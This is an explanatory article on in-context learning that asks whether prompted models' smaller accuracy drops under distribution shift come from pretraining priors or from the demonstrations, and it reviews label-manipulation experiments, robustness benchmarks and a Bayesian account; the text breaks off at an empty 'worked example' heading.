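# Does the robustness of few-shot prompting come from pretraining or from the examples in the prompt?

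## Prompting with examples, and what robustness means

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a large language model a few solved examples of a task and an unsolved case, and the model continues the text with an answer. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3. The established alternative was fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on labelled data for one task. When test cases differ from the examples, prompted models often lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones, which has more than one possible explanation.

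### One task, two methods

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text is favourable. Its label space, the set of answers it allows, has two members here: "positive" and "negative". A prompt for it can be as short as this:

```
A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. → positive
Slow, clumsy and far too long. → negative
The plot falls apart after ten minutes. → negative
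I left the cinema grinning. → positive
The best thing I have seen this year. →
```

Each of the four solved lines is a demonstration, an input together with its label. Four demonstrations make the prompt 4-shot; a zero-shot prompt has none and relies on an instruction such as "Say whether this review is positive or negative." To get an answer, researchers usually compare the probabilities that the model gives to the allowed labels and take the highest. In the notation of Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, the prediction is

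$$\arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

where *C* is the label space, the pairs from *x*₁, *y*₁ to *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ are the *k* demonstrations, and *x* is the test review. The zero-shot prediction drops the pairs and keeps only *x*. Because the comparison runs over *C* alone, the model always returns an allowed label, even where some other word would have been the likeliest continuation.

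This is in-context learning, which means doing a task from material in the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text. The four reviews have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. In fine-tuning, developers collect labelled reviews, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues, and adjust the weights step by step to make the right label more probable for each. The model then needs only the test review, and the changes to its weights affect how it responds to every later input.

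"In-context learning" is safest to read as the name of a procedure, since its definition doesn't require a model to learn anything new. Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that their terms leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing the method as a way to activate what a model learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that practitioners often use the term when a model seems to pick up something new.

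Demonstrations can help without teaching the model what counts as praise, because they carry several kinds of information at once. Min and colleagues separate four: the pairing of inputs with labels (the mapping), the kind of text used as inputs, the label space, and the format. An instruction alone can leave much of this unclear. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash and has to guess what the columns should be. One finished table would show which columns to use, even if every time in it were wrong.

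### The same prompt with four sets of labels

To test how much the mapping matters, researchers change the labels but keep the reviews the same. The table shows the sentiment prompt with correct labels and with each of three manipulations. Its last two rows give the answers of two hypothetical models. One recognizes which answers the task allows but ignores which label goes with which review. The other gets the mapping only from the demonstrations.

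| | Correct | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. | positive | negative | bar | negative |
| Slow, clumsy and far too long. | negative | negative | foo | positive |
| The plot falls apart after ten minutes. | negative | positive | foo | positive |
| I left the cinema grinning. | positive | positive | bar | negative |
| **Test review:** The best thing I have seen this year. | | | | |
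| Answer of a model that ignores the labels | positive | positive | a guess | positive |
| Answer of a model that follows the labels | positive | a guess | bar | negative |

With correct labels the two models give the same answer, which is why an ordinary accuracy score cannot tell them apart.

Random labels are drawn from the label space, so they carry no information about the mapping. In the draw shown, one favourable review and one unfavourable review have kept their true labels and the other two have not. Over many draws, a model that follows the labels averages 50%, while a model that ignores them does as well as it would with correct labels. Many draws are necessary because four coin tosses reproduce the correct labels one time in sixteen, and the fully swapped labels just as often. With sixteen demonstrations, each of these outcomes has a chance of one in 65,536. Min and colleagues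 give each label an equal chance, whereas Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, draw from the labels of the training set. If nine reviews in ten were favourable, the equal draw would also misstate how common favourable reviews are, while the draw from the training set would not.

Arbitrary labels are words or symbols unrelated to the task that consistently replace the original labels. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) replaces "negative" with "foo" and "positive" with "bar". Because the replacement is consistent, a model can learn the mapping from the demonstrations, and only from them. A model that ignores how the demonstrations pair reviews with labels may still recognize that the test review is positive, but it can't tell whether to answer "foo" or "bar". *What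 In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) uses numbers, letters and symbols, and randomly reassigns them to classes for every prompt, because a model can associate even "0" with "negative" from pretraining.

Flipped labels swap the two answers consistently, so the demonstrations contradict the ordinary meaning of the words, and the imaginary models give opposite answers. Wei and colleagues leave the labels of the test reviews unflipped. A model that would score 80% with correct demonstrations therefore scores 20% if it follows flipped ones perfectly, so a low score indicates that a model follows its prompt. If a model has accuracy *a* with correct labels and follows the flipped ones on a share *f* of the test reviews, its score is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. If *f* is one half, the score is 50% whatever *a* is, the same as guessing on every review. "Override" should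 therefore mean following the demonstrations where they contradict what the model would otherwise answer, more often than chance would produce. On a task with two labels, that means accuracy clearly below 50%.

### What a model brings to the prompt

The model that ignores the labels still gets the test review right because of its pretraining prior, which is the answer it would give, or the task it would assume, before seeing any demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues call this the "pre-training preference", and Wei and colleagues use the term "semantic priors". The simplest way to measure the prior is to delete the four solved reviews and ask zero-shot, but the result also depends on the instruction. Given a bare review and no instruction, a model might simply write the review's next sentence and score poorly, even if it could separate praise from complaint perfectly well. A few demonstrations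 would then raise its score just by making the task clear. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which a model uses the demonstrations to learn how inputs map to labels.

Training after pretraining can also shift the prior. Many developers instruction-tune their models, which means training them further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. These collections often include sentiment classification.

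The prior contains at least two kinds of knowledge. One is what the label words mean, such as that "positive" means the writer liked the thing. The other is knowledge of the task, such as that a person who leaves a cinema grinning has probably enjoyed the film. Arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar" remove the help of the label words but leave the knowledge of the task intact. A model that can already sort reviews by tone only needs to find out which group "bar" refers to, and with two labels a single demonstration is enough. Learning from four reviews how to tell praise from complaint would be much harder. So success with "foo" and "bar" shows that the model used the pairing of reviews and labels, but not how much it learned from it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge something close to this about their own setup. They note that a model may map the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts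 from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

The same caution applies to flipped labels. A model that writes "negative" beside every favourable review has given up the usual meanings of the two labels, but it still has to identify the favourable reviews, and it can do that with what it knew before it saw the prompt.

Some mappings are not covered by any prior a model learns in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, in which the model has to identify who wrote each message. Pretraining may give a model a general notion of what identifying an author involves, but it can't have included information about how these two people write.

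### Data that differ from the examples

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that the demonstrations or training examples come from and the data on which researchers test the model. The concept is hard to define precisely for language, which *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes partly to the difficulty of defining a natural distribution of language. A prompted model also draws on both its pretraining text and the examples in its prompt, but this definition compares the test data only with the examples. Kettle reviews therefore count as a shift from four film reviews in the prompt, though they are hardly a shift from the pretraining text, which will have contained plenty of them.

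*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shift. The simplest is a new domain, where the task stays the same but the subject or source of the text changes. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses an example that fits the sentiment prompt, a shift from viewers' short film reviews to reviews of commercial products. The vocabulary changes, and some words change from positive to negative. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a serious complaint about a car's steering.

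Small perturbations are slight edits to individual test inputs. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) collects edits meant to change a model's answer without changing the meaning, such as typing errors ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"), synonyms for important words, and stray web addresses. Automatic methods for producing such edits often damage the meaning, so Wang and colleagues had people check the results. Si and colleagues also count the opposite kind of edit, in which an expert changes the correct answer by changing as little of the text as possible. For example, "I left the cinema groaning" differs by one word from the fourth demonstration. A model that handles "fo01ish" because it is not very sensitive to details could therefore fail on "groaning".

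Misleading surface cues, also called spurious correlations, are features that go along with the right answer in the examples but not in the test data. If every favourable film review in a training set ended with an exclamation mark, a model could score well by looking for the mark, but it would then misjudge an angry review that ended with one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", and the first sentence contains every word of the second. But "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the words are the same. In a standard training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which the rule "shared words mean yes" gives the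 right answer and 261 in which it fails, so training does little to correct a model that relies on the rule. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for the same weakness in recognising paraphrases, with pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

In all of these cases, the inputs change but the rule that assigns the correct answer stays the same. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) therefore treats both new domains and adversarial edits as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs. The rule can also change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once signaled dislike becoming slang for something good. Old knowledge does not protect against this kind of change and may make things worse.

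### The robustness gap

The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on data like the examples minus its accuracy on shifted data. In a hypothetical case, a fine-tuned model labels 94% of film reviews and 82% of product reviews correctly, while a model prompted with the four film reviews labels 84% and 80% correctly. The gaps are 12 points and 4 points. By this measure the prompted model is three times as robust, but the fine-tuned model labels more product reviews correctly. A program that always answered "positive" would have no gap on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, because it would score 50% on both.

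The gap also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Product reviews may be harder to judge than film reviews, for any model and with any examples. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data, calls the measurement of such drops "a crucial but subtle question" and chooses the comparison case by case. For a prompted model, an easy check is to replace the film reviews in the prompt with four product reviews. If the invented model still scored 80% on product reviews, the 4-point gap would reflect the difficulty of the new reviews, not the mismatch between the examples and the test data.

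A small gap could mean that the model learned the task from its demonstrations well enough to apply it to a different kind of data, or that it relied on them so little that a mismatch could not hurt its performance.

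## How much accuracy prompted models lose under shift

In 2022, Si and colleagues gave a prompted model and several fine-tuned models the same shifted tests, and the prompted model had much smaller robustness gaps than the fine-tuned ones. Later studies found a similar advantage for large prompted models over small fine-tuned ones. The advantage varies widely between tasks, and it mostly disappears when the two methods use the same model and the same number of examples.

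### GPT-3 against smaller fine-tuned models

Si and colleagues prompted OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which they treat as a version of GPT-3 and also call GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models were mainly BERT and RoBERTa, older language models with 123 to 354 million weights in the main comparisons. BERT and RoBERTa trained on labelled data, while the prompt for code-davinci-002 held only eight or 16 examples chosen at random from the same data.

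The researchers tested new domains with MRQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark with six datasets for training and six from other sources for testing. They used one fixed prompt, with eight demonstrations from the training datasets, for all six test sets. They tested perturbations with AdvGLUE, an altered version of a standard collection of language tasks called GLUE. To test the effect of misleading surface cues, they took 16 demonstrations from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and tested on HANS. They also took 16 from QQP, a set of question pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, and tested on PAWS. The MRQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other scores are accuracy.

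| Examples → shifted test | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Gap | code-davinci-002, prompted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA source → target domains | 81.6 → 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 2.6 |
| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |

The prompted model starts lower in every row, and on HANS that accounts for its entire advantage. RoBERTa scored higher on HANS itself, 77.1% against 75.3%, and has the larger gap only because it did much better on MNLI. The prompted model, code-davinci-002, was also much less accurate on HANS when the second sentence was a run of words from the first but did not follow from it. It was right 53.7% of the time on pairs like "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" and "The pilot laughed", and 42.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from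 guessing, on pairs like "If the pilot slept, the nurse drove" and "The pilot slept". When the second sentence did follow, it scored 84.0% and 87.2%. Si and colleagues think this bias toward answering that the second sentence follows most likely comes from pretraining, since 16 random demonstrations are unlikely to have taught it.

A lower starting score cannot explain the other results so easily. On PAWS the prompted model scored 34 points higher than RoBERTa. In the film-review part of AdvGLUE, the prompted model fell from 96.1% to 78.4% and RoBERTa fell from 96.0% to 58.5%. On another set of film reviews, where experts had made small edits that reversed the correct answer, the prompted model went from 94.1% to 93.6% while BERT went from 93.8% to 84.2%. AdvGLUE does include exceptions, such as the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, where a fine-tuned model called ALBERT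 scored 63.8% on the altered inputs and code-davinci-002 scored 57.4%.

The result also depends on the model. With the same 16 QQP demonstrations, text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, fell from 72.4% on QQP to 42.4% on PAWS, close to the fine-tuned models. The much smaller text-curie-001 lost only 8.0 points, less than code-davinci-002, but it scored just 40.1% on QQP. The number of demonstrations also mattered. With four, code-davinci-002 scored higher on PAWS (80.5%) than on QQP (78.2%). Adding 12 more raised its QQP score and lowered its PAWS score.

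### Demonstrations from the source and from the target

On MRQA, Si and colleagues also replaced the eight source demonstrations with eight from each target dataset, to test whether mismatched examples explained the 2.6-point gap. They report an average score of 77.2 with either prompt, though the six scores they list for the source prompt average 77.9, which doesn't affect the conclusion. On individual datasets, the source prompt did up to 3.6 points better and up to 1.7 points worse. The gap therefore seems to reflect how hard the target questions are for this model, whichever examples are in the prompt.

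The researchers, crediting Min and colleagues, suggest that demonstrations possibly serve mainly to specify the task and give the model less information about the distribution of inputs. The result fits that explanation, but it comes from one model and one kind of task, in which the answer can be found in a passage. The model does not ignore its demonstrations in general, since skewed demonstrations strongly changed its answers in the researchers' tests of social bias.

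### Effective robustness

To compare models that start from different scores, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used a measure called effective robustness, which researchers had developed for image classifiers. It is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy on familiar data predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness} = s_{\text{shift}} - \beta(s_{\text{ref}})$$

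Here *s*_ref is the model's score on the reference data, *s*_shift is its score on the shifted data, and β is a trend line, fitted to fully fine-tuned models, that predicts a typical fine-tuned model's shifted score from its reference score. Fully fine-tuned models therefore average about zero on this measure. The line is approximately straight once each score *p* is converted to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%.

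Awadalla and colleagues tested more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. They compared accuracy on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, with accuracy on 15 shifted datasets, including questions about Amazon reviews, medical articles and school science textbooks. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend whatever their architecture, as did models trained with methods designed to increase robustness. Prompted models followed a higher trend, with better accuracy on the shifted datasets than fine-tuned models that matched them on SQuAD. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the shifted datasets, so the prompted model lost less accuracy but did not end up more accurate.

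Zero-shot models were on the higher trend too, so effective robustness does not require demonstrations. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 labelled examples, scores on SQuAD rose with the number of examples and effective robustness fell. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between RoBERTa and GPT-3, because the pretrained model stays the same and only the amount of task-specific training changes.

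Some datasets don't fit this pattern. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, prompting improved robustness only for the larger models GPT-J and OPT 175B. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, every model scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was little loss for prompting to prevent. All the results measure loss relative to SQuAD, and a different reference dataset could give different trends.

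### Average and worst-case drops

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, calculated two drops for each shift, so that a harder test set would not pass for a lack of robustness. Let SS be the score with examples and test data both from the source domain, TT the score with both from the target domain, and ST the score with source examples and target test data. Then

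$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

The source drop is the usual robustness gap. It equals the target drop plus SS − TT, the difference in difficulty between the two domains. On MRQA, code-davinci-002 did equally well with either set of demonstrations, so its average target drop was zero.

The benchmark covers seven tasks and over 14,000 shifts across 21 models. Each task has several domains that can serve as source or target. For four of the tasks, the table compares GPT-4, prompted with four demonstrations, to the best fine-tuned model. Scores are F1 averaged over the domains, and the worst drop is the largest for any pair of domains. Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies the opinions in a text about particular features, such as a laptop's battery.

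| Task | Model | Same domain | Other domain | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Natural language inference | Fine-tuned | 91.0 | 89.0 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | Fine-tuned | 74.4 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 6.9 |
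| Question answering | Fine-tuned | 83.7 | 83.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

In sentiment analysis, GPT-4's worst source drop mostly reflects a harder target domain. The drop is larger than the fine-tuned model's, which would make GPT-4 look less robust, but its worst target drop is only 2.0 points, so demonstrations from the target domain would hardly have helped. Source drops generally reflect differences in domain difficulty for the prompted models in this study, with rank correlations between the two of 0.79 to 0.99 across the seven tasks.

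Averaged over all models, the methods differed most in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where fine-tuned models lost 23.0 points and prompted ones lost 3.4. In plain sentiment analysis, they lost 3.5 and 1.3 points. Fine-tuned models lost less than three points on average in the other five tasks, which left little room for prompting to reduce the drop. In natural language inference and question answering, the fine-tuned model was also more accurate on unfamiliar domains. Calderon and colleagues found that additional demonstrations usually raised accuracy but sometimes slightly widened the drop. To limit costs, they tested prompted models on only three domains and 600 examples per task, so the worst-case figures for these models cover few shifts.

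Results on artificially altered inputs are equally uneven. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applied 66 kinds of alteration to 21 datasets. When a distracting sentence was added to each SQuAD passage, text-davinci-003 with three demonstrations fell from 89.6 to 68.0 F1, while fine-tuned BERT fell from 87.1 to 32.5. But when words in the question were changed, BERT lost 7.7 points and text-davinci-003 lost 9.6. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuned reading models often match words between question and passage without working out the answer. This likely explains the contrast, because a distracting sentence that repeats the question's words exploits that habit much more than a reworded question does.

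Chen and colleagues also report that the prompted model's average performance fell by as much as 35.74% in natural language inference and 43.59% in sentiment analysis. On film reviews it often answered "neutral", which was not an allowed label. Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning taught the model to give that answer. An evaluation that scored only the allowed labels would miss this error.

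### Unequal models and familiar tests

The fine-tuned models in these comparisons are usually hundreds of times smaller than the prompted ones, and size alone can affect robustness. Du and colleagues report that large versions of BERT and RoBERTa have smaller gaps than the base versions, but Awadalla and colleagues found almost no relation between size and effective robustness among fine-tuned models. Both findings can hold because larger models also do better on familiar data, and effective robustness subtracts the gain predicted from that improvement. Size matters for prompted models too. Using arbitrary labels, Wei and colleagues gave models film-review demonstrations from one dataset and tested them on another. Small models lost up to 36%, while larger ones scored 90% or more whichever dataset supplied the demonstrations.

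Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with the same number of examples. The two methods generalized similarly to challenge datasets, and results for both varied widely with model size and the number of examples. The same held for another family of models, Pythia, and for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that prompting is inherently more robust. The study doesn't show what happens after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples, which is the usual practice. Awadalla and colleagues saw robustness fall as the number of fine-tuning examples grew.

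Fully fine-tuned models do not always fail under shift. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists 14 pairs of training and shifted test sets where a fine-tuned model has over 90% accuracy on the standard test and "does not break" on the shifted one. The paper criticizes other researchers for comparing new general-purpose models with weak baselines.

The other confound is that a prompted model may have been trained on the test data. HANS and PAWS came out in 2019, three years before Si and colleagues ran their tests, and most of the MRQA datasets are older. If a model has seen both the familiar and the shifted test set in pretraining, its gap will look too small, and if it has seen only the familiar one, its gap will look too large. *ThinkBench* (2025) suggests that the second case occurred with reasoning questions. Every model tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview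 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on newly constructed variants than on the original questions, which the paper attributes to the models having already encountered the originals to some extent. Pretraining can matter even if a model hasn't seen the exact questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

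### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies do not support a general advantage for prompting under shift, although few of them repeat the original experiments with newer models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. The models learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and are tested on languages increasingly distant from the one in the examples. Fine-tuning did better on the original language, and the two methods did almost equally well on the distant ones. Performance therefore dropped less with prompting, but again only because it started lower.

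On ordinary classification, prompted models still tend to start out behind fine-tuned models when the labels follow specialized definitions. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a fine-tuned BERT beat a prompted model at detecting how German news articles frame climate change, though the study used one model of each kind and a single data split. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment but trailed it on genre and topic, where the label sets depend on specific guidelines.

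Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, list robustness among the benefits that prompted classifiers miss out on. They trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt, and accuracy improved on related tasks outside the training set. But the trained models sometimes failed when the data stayed the same and the prompt asked for a completely different classification. Adding general instruction-following training reduced these failures, so fine-tuning can improve or damage robustness depending on the training data.

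Developers can also combine prompting with fine-tuning by training a model on prompts that contain demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal representations. Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations gained little from prompts with demonstrations closely related to the input. Training with similar demonstrations made models less accurate on inputs that had no close match in the prompt, and more likely to copy labels from it. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations in training restored accuracy across the whole range of similarity.

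## The argument that stable pretrained knowledge explains the robustness

If a prompted model takes little from its demonstrations, it should lose little when they stop resembling the test data. Si and colleagues came close to this explanation when they linked their robustness results to the random-label experiments of Min and colleagues. The full argument has five steps:

1. Prompted models lose less accuracy under distribution shift than fine-tuned models do.
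2. The answers of prompted models depend little on the labels in the demonstrations.
3. Prompted models therefore rely on task knowledge that pretraining fixed in their weights.
4. That knowledge works about as well on shifted inputs as on familiar ones.
5. So the robustness comes from the pretraining prior, and it should vanish on tasks for which pretraining supplies no prior.

### Observations and inferences

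Studies have found that prompted models lose less performance under distribution shift than fine-tuned ones, though the evidence comes mostly from large prompted models and small fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models also start with pretrained knowledge, so the argument needs to explain why it protects them less. A natural explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights and can replace general knowledge with patterns that suit only the training data. This would explain why effective robustness fell as Awadalla and colleagues added fine-tuning examples, and why Mosbach and colleagues, who used only a few, found little difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

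The weak dependence on labels is also an observation, but it concerns only one manipulation. Min and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, and accuracy fell by no more than about five percentage points. That result doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong in a consistent way.

Min and colleagues infer from this that models rely on pretraining, and they word the inference cautiously, writing that the model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and use its prior instead. They also distinguish two senses of learning a task. In the strict sense, a model learns which label goes with which input, and their results suggest that models do not do this. In a broader sense, it adapts to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format, and their models did that. The argument about robustness depends on the strict sense, because a model that adapted closely to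 the kind of text in its prompt could still perform worse when the text changed.

The argument assumes that pretrained knowledge works equally well on shifted inputs, which has to be tested. It would be circular to take the small robustness gap as proof that the knowledge is stable and then use that stability to explain the gap. Comparing zero-shot accuracy on familiar and shifted data would provide an independent check. The zero-shot models that Awadalla and colleagues tested were more robust than their scores on familiar data predicted, which gives the assumption some support. But fixed weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, since a model may know far more about film reviews than about insurance contracts. Its knowledge can also be stable and wrong, as with the bias on HANS that Si and colleagues trace to pretraining.

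The conclusion combines an inference about the past results with a prediction about new tasks. The prediction needs careful wording, because a model that neither knows a task nor learns it from the prompt will guess on all data and so have no robustness gap. A useful test therefore needs a task that pretraining could not have taught but on which demonstrations raise accuracy well above chance. Researchers can then change the inputs and measure how much accuracy falls.

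### Four hypotheses about what demonstrations do

"Relying on the prior" could describe several different processes. At one extreme, the model ignores its demonstrations, and its answer to the test input *x* is the same as it would be without them. If *D* stands for the demonstrations, then

$$P(y \mid D, x) = P(y \mid x)$$

On a second hypothesis, the demonstrations select a task that the model already knows. They show it reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and it recognizes sentiment classification and applies what it learned in pretraining. Pan and colleagues express this by saying that the model uses the inputs and the labels but not the way they pair up:

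$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Swapping the labels of two demonstrations would then make no difference to the answer.

Demonstrations could also teach a new mapping over features that the model already has. Suppose pretraining gave the model a feature φ(*x*) that separates praise from complaint. The demonstrations then only need to specify a function *g* from that feature to the labels, so that the answer is *g*(φ(*x*)). With two labels, this takes very few examples.

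In the most demanding case, the model has to learn a new rule from the demonstrations, including which properties of the input matter. For example, a company might have a private system for sorting complaints, in which the category depends on details that no outsider would think to look for. The model would have to find those details by comparing the demonstrations.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it is the whole explanation. "Chance" means the accuracy of guessing, and the flipped-label row assumes that the test inputs' labels are not flipped.

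| Test | Demonstrations ignored | Known task selected | New mapping over known features | New rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Same accuracy as with correct labels or with no demonstrations | About the same as with correct labels | Chance, unless the model falls back on its prior | Chance, unless the model falls back on its prior |
| Arbitrary labels | Chance | Chance, because no known task uses them | Well above chance after a few demonstrations | Above chance, but only after many demonstrations |
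| Flipped labels | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls below chance (override) | Accuracy falls below chance, but only after many demonstrations |
| Source or target demonstrations | Equal scores | Equal scores if both sets point to the same task | Equal scores if the features work in both domains | Better scores with target demonstrations, unless the rule is the same in both domains and easy to find |
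| A new task | No gain from demonstrations | No gain from demonstrations | Gain only if known features can express the task | Gain with enough demonstrations |

Random labels don't distinguish these hypotheses well, because any model with a usable prior can rely on it when the demonstrations are uninformative. Arbitrary and flipped labels are better for testing whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels. To test whether a model learns a new rule or only maps features it already has to new labels, researchers need a task whose relevant features the model lacks.

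Comparing source and target demonstrations also doesn't distinguish between three of the four hypotheses. Code-davinci-002 did equally well on MRQA with either set, and each of the three could explain that. The model might have ignored both sets. It might have recognized from either set that the task was to find the answer in the passage, which it already knew how to do. Or it might have learned from the demonstrations how long an answer should be and how to phrase it, while its ability to find the answer came from pretraining and worked in every domain. Equal scores are evidence only against the hypothesis that the model builds a rule from the eight examples, since such a rule would probably include some peculiarities of the source data.

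Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested a similar set of hypotheses on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They altered either the labels or the inputs of three classification tasks, which covered customer reviews, film reviews and news topics. To alter the labels, they used a fixed function that turned each one into a different string. Accuracy on this version was near chance with few demonstrations, but with 32 demonstrations the largest model averaged above 80 on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The model can't have done this only by selecting a complete task it had learned in pretraining, since pretraining is very unlikely to have included the altered task.

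In the input version, a function transformed the review text and left the labels unchanged. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general learning procedure should handle either change, because the two tasks are essentially the same. But on the input version, the largest Llama 2 stayed near or below chance no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. The researchers conclude that models combine tasks they already know, for example by classifying the sentiment and then translating the label, which amounts to a new mapping over known features.

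The failure on altered inputs is weaker evidence than the large contrast between the two versions suggests. To check that the altered task was learnable, Li and colleagues fitted a simple statistical classifier to the same 32 demonstrations, and it reached an F1 of only about 50, compared with 41 for guessing. The demonstrations evidently contained little usable information about the altered text, so even a competent learner would have had trouble.

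### Prompting as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of how a model could use demonstrations without learning anything new. Bayesian inference means raising or lowering the odds on a hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. In their theory, each document in the pretraining text has a hidden "concept" that ties its sentences together. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences.

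A prompt sets the same problem. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the words "Marie Curie was" should lead to "Polish", because the examples fit the part of a biography that links names to nationalities. In symbols, with θ standing for a concept and a finite set of concepts,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

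The model averages the answers that the different concepts would give, weighted by how probable each concept is in light of the prompt. Let θ* be the concept that really generated a prompt with *n* demonstrations. The odds of any rival θ against it are

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} \; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. In the second factor, *r*ₙ(θ) is the log of how much better or worse the rival predicts the prompt, averaged over the demonstrations. If it settles at a negative value, the rival's odds shrink exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

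Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary documents, though, because they jump abruptly between topics, such as from a sentence about Einstein to one about Gandhi, and these jumps add noise. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations, the model still infers the right concept if the information inside each demonstration outweighs the noise from the jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the true concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining text.

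### A worked example

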